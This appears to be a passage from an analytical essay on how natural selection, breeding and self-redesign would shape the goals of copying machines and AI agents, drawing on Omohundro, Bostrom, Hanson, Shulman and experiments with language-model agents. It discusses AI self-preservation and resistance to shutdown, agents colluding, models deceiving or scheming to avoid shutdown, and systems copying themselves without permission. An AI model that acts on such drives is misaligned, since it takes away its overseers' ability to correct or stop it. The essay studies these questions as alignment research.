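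In one experiment, an agent could solve mathematics problems directly, which took 0.2 units off its score, or use a software tool, which took off 0.7. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. If the agent could solve an easy problem either way, it gained 1 unit without the tool and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem, using the tool raised the agent's expected score if it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

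Han and colleagues trained some versions of the model to use the tool, then gave them easy problems for several rounds and tested them on hard ones. The share of hard problems on which they used it changed as follows:

| Model | Tool use before | After five rounds | Accuracy before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained by DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
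| Trained by GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO trains it with rewards. Both improved the model at first, but after five rounds it was slightly less accurate than the original. On easy problems, the agents had learned a habit that didn't suit hard ones.

In another experiment, eight agents decided whether to collude in each of three rounds, and all of them saw the results before the next round. If at least four colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20 per cent. If fewer did, each colluder lost 20 per cent, while those that refused kept their capital. At first 77 per cent of the untrained agents colluded, compared with 57 per cent of those trained with DPO and 36 per cent of those trained with GRPO. Collusion then increased even among the trained agents. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures reduced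 collusion, often almost to zero.

At 36 per cent, a group of eight contains about three colluders on average, one short of the threshold. If the agents decided independently, about 31 per cent of groups would still reach four by chance, and their success would encourage the others. The samples are probably small, because the initial percentages match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 decisions, the number that seven games with eight agents each would produce.

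Han and colleagues conclude that present training methods offer only limited protection, but their third experiment is more encouraging. In it, groups of agents bargained over a value that some were told to raise and others to lower. Agents trained by DPO to keep to their roles rarely broke them over six rounds, while untrained agents did so increasingly often.

Without reproduction, the whole change falls under the transmission term of the Price equation. Selection could act on it if somebody copied the records of successful agents into new ones, because the new agents would then start with the habits that had helped the earlier ones succeed.

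### What people supplied

| | Source of variants | What success depended on | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Random bit flips | Copying before deletion | Virtual computer, memory, reaper |
| Avida | Random mutations | Copying speed, helped by rewards | Virtual computer, rewards |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Proposals from a language model | Test scores and few earlier offspring | Language models, tests, archive |
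| Simulated market | Rewriting without knowledge of the goal | Profit | Language model, market rules, copying |
| Hintze's genome experiments | Errors in recitation | Cheap, accurate copying | The box, computing budget, first genome |
| Han and colleagues' agents | Learning from rewards | Rewards, with no copying | Language models, tasks, rewards |

Hintze argues that such dependence doesn't disqualify a replicator, since a virus needs a host cell and people need amino acids that their bodies can't make. This is right, and it fits the loose definition of a replicator used here. But unlike a host cell, the experimenters could decide to end their experiments or change what the experiments rewarded. None of the experiments required a lineage to find its own computers or electricity, or to keep going while somebody tried to delete it. Müller and colleagues cite studies of AI systems that copied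 themselves without permission, which bear more directly on whether a lineage could do these things.

Researchers often isolated their programs deliberately. Ray used a virtual computer partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might have spread like viruses and been hard to eradicate. Hintze also ran programs in a restricted environment, as did Zhang and colleagues. Organisms in the box had no network access and couldn't read one another's files, so a discovery could spread only by descent.

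The experiments with language models were also short. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 rounds and the market for 25, too few to show an effect as slow as the spread of Harris's locked copies, which took hundreds of generations.

The most direct test of which process governs artificial lineages would be to make a lineage that redesigns itself compete for the same resources with one that varies blindly. None of these experiments did that. Hintze suggests a method that might suit such a test, in which a model copies its weights exactly and then trains the copy on a collection of texts that it also inherits and varies. This would avoid both having to train a new model from scratch and the damage from random changes to the weights. He didn't test the method, and he would call it "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution.

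## What goals selection, breeding and redesign would each produce

In 12 of Hintze's populations, selection produced programs that copied themselves exactly, though the programs had no goal of doing so. A more capable machine might have goals, meaning that it would choose actions for the results it expects. Its goals would depend on whether selection, a breeder or a designer shaped it.

### Drives and fitness

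Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, but it mostly produces creatures with drives to seek some things and avoid others, rather than a desire for as many descendants as possible. Human ancestors who liked sweet fruit and sex left more children than those who didn't, and people today have inherited both tastes. But couples use contraception without feeling that it defeats the purpose of sex, and few men offer sperm to every clinic that will take it, although that would be the easiest way to father dozens of children. Estep calls reproduction the "primary terminal goal" of humans, meaning the final goal that all the others serve. That fits what selection favoured in the past, but it describes most people's aims poorly.

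Drives reduce the amount of planning an agent has to do. A robot with 20 possible actions at each of ten steps would have to compare about ten trillion plans to find the one that produces the most copies of itself. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an agent with many values avoids most of this search, because its values direct it to the steps that seemed to work in the past.

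Suppose most of the ore in a crater is in red rock. A robot that digs wherever the rock is red gets 95 per cent as much ore per hour of digging as one that plans every move, but the planner spends a tenth of its time planning. If robots make copies in proportion to the ore they collect, the simple robot makes about 6 per cent more (0.95/0.9), and the habit of digging red rock spreads. If its descendants then move to a plain where red rock contains little ore, they will still dig it, much as people go on eating sugar when food is plentiful.

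Selection can also produce a wish for descendants if the wish leads to having more of them. Where contraception is common, people who want many children will have more than people who merely like sex. Suppose 1 per cent of a population has this wish, leaves three children for every two that others leave, and always passes the wish on. This group would outnumber the rest after about 11 generations, or roughly 300 years. Real children inherit their parents' wishes much less reliably. Similarly, a machine that plans well and often meets new conditions might do better with the general goal of making copies than with a taste for red rock. The gap between drives and fitness could therefore be narrower in very capable machines.

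### With and without mates

Any lineage under selection tends to acquire drives to keep its members working, gain resources and make copies. Selection favours self-maintenance only as far as it leads to more copies. Pacific salmon, for example, stop eating on the way to their spawning grounds and die soon after they spawn. If the same material could either keep an old robot going long enough to make two more copies or build three new robots now, selection will usually favour the new robots.

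Other familiar drives come from sex. Stags fight over females, and peacocks grow tails that peahens prefer, even though the tails make them easier for predators to catch. Where a male can't be sure which young are his, selection may favour jealousy. A machine that copies itself has no mates to win or guard, so selection would not favour these drives in its lineage. The lineage could still evolve to exploit others, as Ray's parasites did.

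Something like display could return if machines depended on people to copy them. Plants evolved bright petals because they need to attract bees, even though bees aren't their mates. Similarly, if people copied an assistant only when they liked it, selection could favour charm, flattery or the traits that Harris counts as deception.

Caring for offspring also takes a different form without sex, because a copying machine normally passes its whole description to its offspring. A sexual parent passes only half of its genes to each child, and full siblings share half of theirs on average.

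### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative. Let C be the number of offspring that the helper gives up, B the number of extra offspring that the recipient has, and r their relatedness. Helping spreads if

rB > C

For full siblings r is 1/2, because the parent who passed on a given gene had two copies of it and had an even chance of giving the sibling the same one. For exact copies r is 1. Suppose one robot has enough ore to build three offspring, and the robot beside it is better placed and could build four with it. If the two are siblings, rB is 2, which is less than the three offspring the first robot would give up, so selection favours keeping the ore. If they are exact copies, rB is 4, so selection favours handing it over.

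The same arithmetic explains some conflicts between parents and offspring. A chick's relatedness to itself is 1 and to its full sibling 1/2, so selection favours taking the sibling's food until the sibling loses twice as much as the chick gains. The mother is equally related to both, so selection on her favours stopping the chick as soon as the sibling's loss exceeds the chick's gain. Exact copies have a relatedness of 1 to each other, so this conflict disappears among them.

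Relatedness has a more precise meaning, which the Price equation brings out. Let z be 1 for a machine that helps its partner and 0 for one that doesn't, and let z′ be the partner's value. Each machine's number of offspring is some basic number plus Bz′ minus Cz, so the selection term is proportional to

B Cov(z′, z) − C Var(z) = Var(z) × (rB − C)

where Var(z) is the variance of z, and r stands for Cov(z′, z)/Var(z). This r depends on how closely partners match in this one trait, compared with the rest of the population. It can be zero even if they have nearly all their code in common.

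A million identical robots might all help whichever robot is nearest until a copying error removes the helping routine from one of them. The mutant differs from the others in only a few lines of code, but if the robots mix freely, it meets helpers as often as any other robot does, so relatedness (r) is about 0. It receives help without giving any, and its line spreads. If the robots stay close to the ones that built them, the mutant's descendants mostly have each other as neighbours and get little help. The robots could also help only those whose program fingerprints exactly match their own, but that would work only until a mutant could fake a fingerprint.

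Even when relatedness (r) equals 1, cooperation has to evolve or be designed. Identical twins have the same genes and still quarrel over toys. Few human ancestors had an identical twin, so selection had little opportunity to produce special drives for dealing with one.

### Copies with the same code

Suppose two robots in a crater run the same program and have one charged battery left between them. Robot 1 is beside a good seam and would dig 30 tonnes with the battery, while Robot 2 would dig 10. If the program's goal is to get as much ore as possible out of the crater, both robots prefer that Robot 1 gets the battery, and Robot 2 will give up the battery even if Robot 2 then stops working for good.

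If the goal is to keep "this machine" running, the two robots will conflict over the battery even without a fault or mutation. Their programs use the same words, but "this machine" refers to Robot 1 in one and Robot 2 in the other, just as two people who both think "I want the last seat" want different things.

Copies can fail to cooperate even when they want the same state of the world. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe an agent that chooses between a red and a green button, forgets which it chose, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it picks green both times, $5 if it picks red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent considers each choice separately and believes its other self will pick green with probability p, it expects 10p dollars from green and 5(1 − p) from red, so it picks red whenever p is below 1/3.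 An agent that plans both choices together picks green both times.

The two runs have the same code and the same goal, but they fail because each expects the other to choose poorly. Robots in a crater would have more reasons to disagree, since each sees a different part of it and may have learned different things. However, they could talk to each other, which the two runs of the agent with the buttons can't do. If the robots share a goal, none of them gains by lying about where the ore is.

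Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours drives that benefit the whole group of copies when machines mostly deal with their own close copies, and drives to protect the individual machine and its offspring when they mostly deal with strangers. A designer can write either goal into the program.

### What the breeder's test favours

Machines that people breed need only pass the breeder's test. Suppose the owners weigh the ore that each robot delivers and copy the best tenth. One robot might aim to deliver ore, another to get a high reading on the scale, and a third to please the inspector. While the scale works and the inspector is honest, all three may deliver the same amount, so the test gives the breeder no reason to prefer the first, even though the three will behave differently when the scale sticks.

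Breeding also leaves alone traits that breeders don't select for. Boudry points out that cattle, sheep and pigs still kick and bleat in distress after thousands of years of domestication, and that farmers have to stun or kill them quickly to avoid a fight. Farmers mostly chose animals that were easy to handle and gave plenty of meat, milk or wool. An animal's willingness to die had little effect on whether it bred, because it had usually bred before slaughter and the farmer could overpower it anyway.

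For contrast, Boudry mentions the cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, bred to be so docile that it wants to be eaten and recommends its best cuts. He suggests that AI developers should perhaps aim for that degree of submission, so that no system ever resists being switched off or reprogrammed.

A breeder could select for docility by switching off every machine without warning and copying only the ones that don't resist. That would work better than hoping for docility as a side effect of other tests. But a machine that resists only during important work would also pass, unless the breeder interrupts important work too.

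### Omohundro's argument

Selection and breeding can change a lineage's goals regardless of what its members want. A machine that redesigns itself will judge each change by the goals it already has. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that almost every sufficiently powerful AI will therefore try to preserve its goals. His argument applies to any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve some goal, however people built it.

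Omohundro gives the example of a robot that plays chess. A better way to search for moves would improve its play in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve itself. But a change that subtly alters its goal could also affect every later game, and the result might be terrible by the standard of its current goal. Omohundro therefore expects such a system to study itself carefully before changing anything. Because later versions will want to make changes too, he also expects it to write its goals down clearly and protect the record. Otherwise, a mutation or a suggestion from an arsonist might turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them.

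Suppose a mining robot's goal is to dig as much ore as possible, and it digs 100 tonnes a year. It could build successor A, which has the same goal and would dig 150 tonnes, or successor B, which is stronger but prefers carving statues and would dig only 20. By the robot's present goal, A is the best option and B is the worst. B would value its statues, but that doesn't affect the choice because the robot's present goal counts only ore.

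The conclusion depends on that last point, because a robot that judged each future by the goals it would have then could give itself a goal that is always met, such as having dug any amount, including none. Omohundro describes a related fault in which the chess robot's goal is to raise the number of wins stored in its memory, so it could change the number without playing chess. He thinks a designer can avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the world outside the robot.

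Omohundro allows three exceptions, which arise because the agent has to store its goals somewhere:

- An agent's goal might refer to its own stored goals. If it wants the stored record to read zero, it has to overwrite the record.
- Storing a complicated set of goals might take so much space that the agent deletes parts it never expects to use.
- An agent might add a desire for revenge, and show others that it has done so, to deter them from attacking. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman.

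He considers the first two unlikely in practice. The third is more interesting because blackmail and war could give machines a reason to change their goals.

### Accepting a replacement

Omohundro also expected the chess robot to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, since it can't play chess while it is off. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) likewise argues that such a system doesn't need to value its own life to resist, because it is still working in nearly every future where it reaches its goal.

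That is true only if no other machine would do the job as well. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* explains self-preservation by the fact that an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. That reason disappears once a better one exists. If the mining robot has to give up its motors to build successor A, it should do so, because A would dig 150 tonnes a year instead of 100. Even if A might have the wrong goal and dig nothing, the exchange is worthwhile when 150p is greater than 100, where p is the probability that A has the right goal. This means p must be above 2/3.

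A robot whose goal is that "this machine" digs ore, or survives, would refuse to be replaced by a better one. A machine would preserve that goal as firmly as any other, so Omohundro's argument can't be used to predict which final goals a machine will have. A lineage that evolved by natural selection before it learned to redesign itself might therefore keep the drives it evolved with. A machine's reaction to a better successor with the same aims would be one sign of where its goals came from. An evolved machine might fight to stay in service, while one that cares only about results would help with the handover.

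### How far the argument reaches

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalized Omohundro's argument as the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal. Bostrom thinks that agents with very different final goals will share several instrumental goals, including surviving, acquiring resources and preserving their goals. Critics have disputed several steps in the argument.

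*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that agents usually have more than one goal, and that what they do depends on all their goals and how much weight each has. Survival may help a chess robot win games, but if the robot wants even more to obey its owner, it will let the owner switch it off. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined agents with randomly chosen desires and found only a bias towards certain choices, including those that preserve the agent's desires and those that leave more options open later. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that leading arguments of this kind don't establish that agents would pursue such goals to a catastrophic degree.

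These criticisms weaken predictions about what a randomly chosen AI would do to people. They weaken the claim about redesign less, because an agent with several goals still has a reason to pass them all on with roughly the same relative weights.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues against goal preservation itself, on the grounds that an agent can abandon a goal without ever being irrational. The agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because once it abandons the goal, it no longer has it. This may be right about what rationality forbids. But Omohundro's agent decides while it still has the goal, and it picks the option that best serves that goal. If the mining robot chooses this way, it will not build the sculptor, even if building it would not be irrational.

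*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that an agent with one overriding goal, such as a machine obsessed with paperclips, would be confined to a very small niche, whereas a mixture of values lets an agent deal with many situations. A mixture is also harder to preserve than a single goal. An agent with a hundred competing drives may not know which of them a proposed change would weaken, and Omohundro himself expects agents to spend effort working out what their goals are.

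### Trusting a successor

The mining robot needs to know whether successor A shares its goal. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that acts only when it can prove the action serves its goal. They found that it has trouble approving a successor whose proof system is as strong as its own.

If the successor is cleverer, the agent can't predict the successor's actions and check them one by one, so the agent needs a general guarantee. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a toddler who has to make sure that an adult will pursue the toddler's goals. If the agent and its successor both rely on the same rules of proof, T, the agent must prove in T that whatever the successor proves in T is true.

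A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", T can already prove S. If T could prove that all statements it proves are true, it could prove this for the statement that 0 equals 1, and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 equals 1. So a consistent T can't prove that everything it proves is true. The agent can still approve a successor with weaker rules if T is strong enough to prove those rules sound. But that successor can approve only a still weaker one, so the lineage loses reasoning power with each generation.

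An agent that trusts its successors without a reason can put off a task forever. Suppose it must press a button but can do so at any time. It waits because it trusts its successor to press the button. The successor trusts the next one and waits too, and so on, so nobody ever presses it. *Embedded Agency* calls this the procrastination paradox.

The obstacle applies even without redesign. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that such an agent can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound. By that standard, it couldn't trust itself tomorrow even if it changed nothing, which suggests that the standard is too high. The paper also describes two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each has a proof that justifies activating the next, and their reasoning power never falls below a fixed level.

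An agent can also settle for probabilities, as the mining robot did when it needed p to be above 2/3. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues use this to sketch proofs that certain agents would see no advantage in modifying themselves. The proofs assume that the world responds only to what an agent does and not to how it thinks, so that nobody punishes it for the programming language of its code, for example. They also assume that the agent never faces a trap like the one with the two buttons. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself on little more than the assumption that its own decisions are good.

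*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also treats probability as a partial way around the obstacle. It adds that a machine that improves itself needs more than the complete description of its parts that von Neumann's machine needed. It also needs an accurate account of how it processes information, makes mistakes and responds to its own changes. For example, the mining robot's description could list every part correctly without explaining why the robot prefers ore to statues.

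Testing has limits too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if candidate successors can depend on the check used to test them, no check that a computer can always finish will approve every good successor and reject every bad one. For example, a candidate could run the check on itself, then work badly if it passes and well if it fails, so either verdict would be wrong. A check can still be safe if it rejects every doubtful case, and an agent that wants above all to preserve its goals can accept losing some good successors.

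An agent therefore can't, in general, be certain that a redesign will preserve its goals, but the goals can still last for a while. If each redesign has a 99 per cent chance of preserving them, they have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 redesigns. If each has a 99.99 per cent chance, that rises to about 99 per cent. An agent that aims to preserve its goals has a reason to seek the higher reliability, but it may not achieve it.

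### Machines without a final goal

Estep objects that Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind a different kind of machine from the ones companies now build. A large language model has no fixed final goal. It works on millions of users' requests at once and, as he puts it, "contains goals as a river contains water". He thinks such a system is unlikely to end up pursuing only the production of paperclips.

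Companies pursue most of the instrumental goals on Omohundro's list on behalf of their models. They protect the models from attack and theft, try to stop competitors from imitating them, improve them, and buy computers and energy for them. They do this for business reasons, whether or not the models want anything.

Estep's thesis of "instrumental succession" is that people will gradually hand these tasks over to AI, until the system has its own tendency to protect and extend itself. He compares this to a car with two sets of controls, in which the autopilot learns from the driver and slowly takes over until the driver's controls no longer work. As a sign of the trend, he cites Anthropic's own figure that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase by May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

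Boudry also thinks people confuse two meanings of "goal". An evolved creature has drives that persist in every situation and serve a lasting self, whereas a program's target is narrow and depends on the task, and the program does nothing unless asked. He quotes Eric Drexler's observation that a single AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for one job and then disappear. It is hard to say what "this machine" would refer to in such a system.

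Defenders of Omohundro can reply that a borrowed goal guides an agent like any other goal while it lasts. *The Veto Variable* argues that if a goal takes time to reach, an earlier shutdown makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. An agent asked to run a mine for a month therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown during that month, although the person who asked may also have told it to stop on request. A reader of Boudry's essay adds that agents already pursue goals over short periods, and expects that agents will soon have fairly coherent goals over long ones. If so, Estep and Boudry describe a stage in the development of machines rather than a lasting feature of them.

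The two sides also interpret the present evidence differently. In some tests, language models have deceived people or schemed to avoid shutdown. Estep thinks imitation explains this better than any drive of the models' own, because their training text is full of people trying to survive. He may well be right, but a machine that resists shutdown through imitation is just as hard to switch off. If its copies inherit the habit and last longer because of it, selection can favour the habit whatever its origin. Estep accepts that his thesis does not rule out a hostile takeover, and that a military system might have something equivalent to a final goal.

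His thesis also has a gap, because companies generally protect their products but retire old models when better ones are ready. An AI that learned to do the same from its controllers would try to keep the company's products competitive and would let newer models replace it, like the mining robot that gives up its motors.

Omohundro and Estep also disagree about resources. Omohundro expects nearly any agent to seek more space, energy and matter, since these help with almost every goal. Estep thinks this treats AI as if it were an organism, born into constant competition, and that a powerful AI with no rivals left might need only a modest defence. How much an agent would seek depends largely on its goal. A robot that has to fill one depot with ore has little use for a second crater, but a robot built to collect as much ore as possible would always have a use for another.

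| Process | Goals it would tend to produce | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection among copying machines | Self-maintenance, resources, making copies, and helping close copies | Drives fit past conditions and may lead to quite different results in new ones |
| Natural selection with sexual reproduction | The same, plus winning mates, display, and care limited by half-relatedness | Machines would reproduce this way only if somebody designed them to |
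| Breeding | Whatever passes the breeder's test | Machines with different goals can pass the same test |
| Self-design | The goals the machine already has, with survival and resources as means | The machine may be unable to tell whether its successor shares those goals |
| Redesign of language models by companies | Users' temporary goals, while the company sees to protection and resources | Agents that work for longer and take over more of the company's tasks may acquire lasting goals |

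## Whether deliberately preserved goals would survive competition

A machine that designs its own successor has a reason to give it the same goals. Suppose every machine passes on its goals perfectly and redesigns everything else. In one crater, half of the robots are expanders, which want there to be as many robots as possible, and the other half are sculptors, which want as many statues as possible.

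Let z in the Price equation be 1 for a sculptor and 0 for an expander. The transmission term is zero because offspring always match their parents, so only selection can consistently change the sculptors' share. Suppose the sculptors spend some of their time carving, and the expanders therefore multiply by 1 per cent more in each period. After 1,000 periods the expanders are ahead by a factor of

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

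The sculptors began as half of the population and are now about 0.005 per cent of it. Their number may have grown, if there was room, and every one of them still has the goal of making statues. Exact copying preserves a lineage's goal but doesn't stop other lineages from outnumbering it.

The sculptors do this badly only because they give up some growth in every period. If they fell 1 per cent behind once and then grew as fast as the expanders, they would still be only 1 per cent behind at the end.

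| When the sculptors fall another 1 per cent behind | Their number after 1,000 periods, relative to the expanders |
|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 99% |
| In every hundredth period | 91% |
| In each of the first 100 periods | 37% |
| In every period | 0.005% |

### Colonists who spend everything on expansion

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes a race in which colonists who want anything besides expansion would be at a disadvantage in every period. Small ships, which he calls seeds, fly to stars, and each seed that survives the trip starts a colony, which grows and then launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so it belongs to whoever lands first.

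Suppose the stars are 10 light-years apart and seeds fly at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 20 years. If one seed in 500 survives, a colony that grows for 100 years and then launches 1,000 seeds founds two new colonies on average. A colony that launches 600 seeds after 90 years founds only 1.2. The early-launching line multiplies more slowly, but it reaches the next star every 110 years instead of every 120. After 1,320 years it has made 12 hops and the later-launching line 11. From then on, the early-launching line finds the stars ahead empty, while the later-launching line finds them taken.

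Another line can then give up some of the remaining 0.2 to launch even earlier. This stops only when each colony at the front founds just one new colony on average, because a line that founded fewer would die out. The front therefore moves at the highest speed that colonists can sustain, and losses between stars offset the enormous growth at each star. Colonists would also devote a lot of resources to protecting their seeds. Hanson calculates that a trillion plain seeds are only as useful as a million that can penetrate twice as far.

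A colony that used even a little of its resources to build statues would have to launch later or send fewer or weaker seeds, and would fall behind. Hanson concludes that the colonists at the front will mainly value whatever keeps them there. He assumes that colonists' values are either diverse or able to mutate, so this could happen even if no lineage changed its goals, provided some colonists had the winning values from the start.

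Most of the colonized universe would eventually lie far behind the front. If the colonists there kept their ancestors' values, they would hurry to catch up instead of building anything lasting. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Resources that allow only slow growth, such as most starlight, would go unused.

Colonists with other goals, such as sculptors, might do well behind the first wave. Hanson mentions that slower waves of colonists with different values could follow it and use what it left. A wave moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would have covered about half as much space at any given time (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). He says that neglecting such waves is perhaps the most serious omission in his analysis. The omission matters for preserved goals because colonists who care only about speed could always reach new territory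 first and still not determine what happens to most of the matter behind them.

Nick Bostrom had a similar worry about minds that live close together. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagines people who run as software and hand over one mental task after another to more efficient specialized programs, until nobody conscious is left. In his other scenario, the minds stay conscious but give up play, art and humour because these no longer help them compete. He suspects that people evolved some of these habits partly to prove their abilities through displays that take effort and resources, and later minds may have more efficient ways to prove what they can do. In both scenarios, anyone who keeps the old pleasures is at a continual disadvantage.

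### Expanding now and carving later

A sculptor could also build only robots for the first 999 periods and start carving in the last one. Until then it would behave exactly like an expander, so selection could not favor one over the other.

Carl Shulman argues that a civilization colonizing space could preserve its goals with almost no loss of speed. He imagines two neighbouring civilizations that start colonizing an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other only wants to spread as fast as possible. Any colonizing probe needs a huge store of knowledge about navigation and manufacturing, so an instruction to create happy lives later might add only a billionth to its data. The data are a small part of the probe's mass, so he supposes that the probe might be a trillionth slower. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall behind by a hundredth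 of a light-year. Uneven distances between stars and collisions with debris would affect the race far more.

Instead of the full instruction, the probes could carry an order to obey later messages, which would travel behind the front. Shulman also expects the happier civilization to use up resources to travel faster at first, as Hanson's colonists do, whenever this leaves more for happy lives in the end, and to stop when few empty stars remain to claim.

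Hanson accepted that this can work for colonists who start with control of a large part of the front. He added that they would need a lot of foresight and self-control to compete as hard as everyone else and then stop. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person with that much patience.

Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without relying on space travel. Like Omohundro, he expects agents with very different long-term goals to seek survival and resources in the meantime. Animals follow drives rather than long-term plans, and they can't choose their children's values. A charitable foundation can't keep its values fixed because it can grow only by hiring people, so its values gradually drift back towards those of the general population. If machines can plan far ahead and copy their goals exactly, selection will favour one long-term goal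 over another much less strongly.

Christiano expects selection to continue and to favour patience. Suppose a robot can carve one statue today, or build more robots and carve 1.05 statues next year. If it values next year's statues at 90 per cent of today's, waiting is worth 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 of a statue, so it carves today. If it values them at 99 per cent, waiting is worth about 1.04 statues, so it builds robots. The impatient robots fall further behind every year and end up in the last row of the table. Likewise, investors who are willing to wait eventually own most of the wealth.

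Hanson's model also leads to patience. In a steadily moving wave, his colonists will wait any length of time for an investment if its returns keep up with the wave. In both accounts, therefore, competition would change which goals are common by removing those that can't wait. The accounts differ on whether the patient survivors would want anything besides more expansion.

Christiano expects deliberately preserved goals to survive competition. He thinks people's wishes for the distant future are closer to their moral views than to their everyday interests, and he expects the future to be more altruistic than the present. *Should we expect the future to be good* criticizes his argument, saying that even if people with our values have more than their share of influence, it is unclear that they will succeed in making the future go well. It finds no principled way to give a precise probability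 that the future will be good, because many unknown factors will interact to produce it. People could therefore keep their goals and most of the resources and still fail, for instance because they misjudged which resources would last.

### Goals that cannot wait

A robot can put off carving because that goal is about how things turn out in the end, but it can't put off a rule about how to behave on the way. A robot with a rule against digging under houses has to leave that ore in the ground in every period, while a robot without the rule digs it up. If the rule reduces growth by 1 per cent, the last row of the table applies, however patient the robot is.

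A patient robot that wanted as few ruined houses as possible over all of history might dig under some houses now so that it could protect more of them later. Selection would then favour it over a robot that refuses to do harm for a later benefit, although both care about houses. This seriously limits the optimistic argument, because much of what people want from machines is that they follow rules about how to behave now, such as being honest and stopping when told to.

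A small disadvantage can matter more in a race than in the growth shown in the table, where 1 per cent less growth leaves a lineage 1 per cent smaller. If two seeds leave together for a star 10 light-years away, one at half the speed of light and the other 1 per cent slower, they arrive after 20 years and about 20.2 years, and the slower seed gets nothing. But if launch times vary randomly by several years, the slower colonists lose only slightly more than half of such races. Shulman's argument therefore holds only if the disadvantage of keeping a goal is small compared with the random variation. A disadvantage of a trillionth easily meets this condition, but carrying a heavy statue on every seed would not.

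### Whether growth ends

If growth never slowed, the robot that values next year's statues at 99 per cent of today's would be patient enough to put off carving every year. After a million years its descendants would still love statues but would never have made one, so an outside observer could not tell them from expanders. This resembles the case of the agent that leaves the button for its successor to press, except that each of the robot's delays looks worthwhile.

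A limit to growth solves this. Once growth falls below about 1 per cent a year, waiting is no longer worthwhile for this robot, so it starts to carve. On Earth, limits on land and energy could slow growth that much. In space, the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than anything can follow, so only those within some billions of light-years are reachable. Shulman points out that without this limit, the result for his two civilizations would be different. If they could travel a trillion trillion light-years, a speed difference of one part in a trillion would leave the slower one a trillion light-years behind, and the faster one would surround it.

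The number of generations before the limit also matters. Hanson's colonists move from star to star, so selection acts at every step. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg have calculated that one solar system has enough energy and material to send probes directly to every galaxy within reach. That might leave only a few generations between the first launch and the last landing. If a lineage made 1 per cent fewer copies than its rival in each of ten generations, the rival would end up only about 10 per cent larger.

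Competition can continue after growth has ended, because lineages can take resources from each other. If the expanders keep putting everything into weapons while the sculptors carve, and capture 1 per cent of the sculptors' remaining territory in each period, the sculptors have 37 per cent of their original territory left after 100 periods. Carving then puts the sculptors at a continual disadvantage again, only later than before.

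How bad this is depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If a small garrison can hold a star against a much larger fleet, the sculptors can use nearly all their other resources as they like. Shulman thinks the distances between stars would help the defenders. At worst, he says, a civilization could use up its resources quickly, before anyone arrived to take them. That would suit a goal such as running a great many happy minds at once, but not a plan to spend a star's energy slowly over trillions of years to get more computation from it as the universe cools.

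### How long goals could last

The example so far has assumed that the sculptors' goal stays the same. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, would make it possible to preserve detailed goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

They also suggest storing whole digital minds that understand the goal, because a written goal may not cover situations its author never imagined. An institution could start up a stored mind, ask how it would apply the goal to a new situation, and compare its answer with the behaviour of the minds now in charge. If those minds had drifted, the institution could replace them with fresh copies. With copies in many places, no local disaster would destroy them all.

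This would deal with drift inside a lineage but not with competition from rivals. Finnveden and his colleagues give their long estimates for an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have set up and equipped to defend itself. A lineage of sculptors that used the same methods could keep its goal intact and still be conquered by stronger rivals. Stable goals could even prolong conflict, because neither side would ever adopt the other's view.

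### Stopping the competition

Agents who each expect to lose something they value through competition have a reason to agree on limits. Hanson (2008) writes that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. These personalities range from those who strip their surroundings bare to those who disturb them as little as possible. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a group, but on larger scales living things mostly compete. Hanson's 1998 model left out coordination between colonies, which he listed as a subject for later work.

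Bostrom argued in 2004 that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changes which kinds of agents do well. In the crater, the robots could agree to tax the expanders. If the expanders grow by a factor of 1.01 relative to the sculptors in each period, a tax of 1 per cent of their numbers or resources reduces that factor to 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, which removes their advantage. The sculptors could then carve in every period without losing ground.

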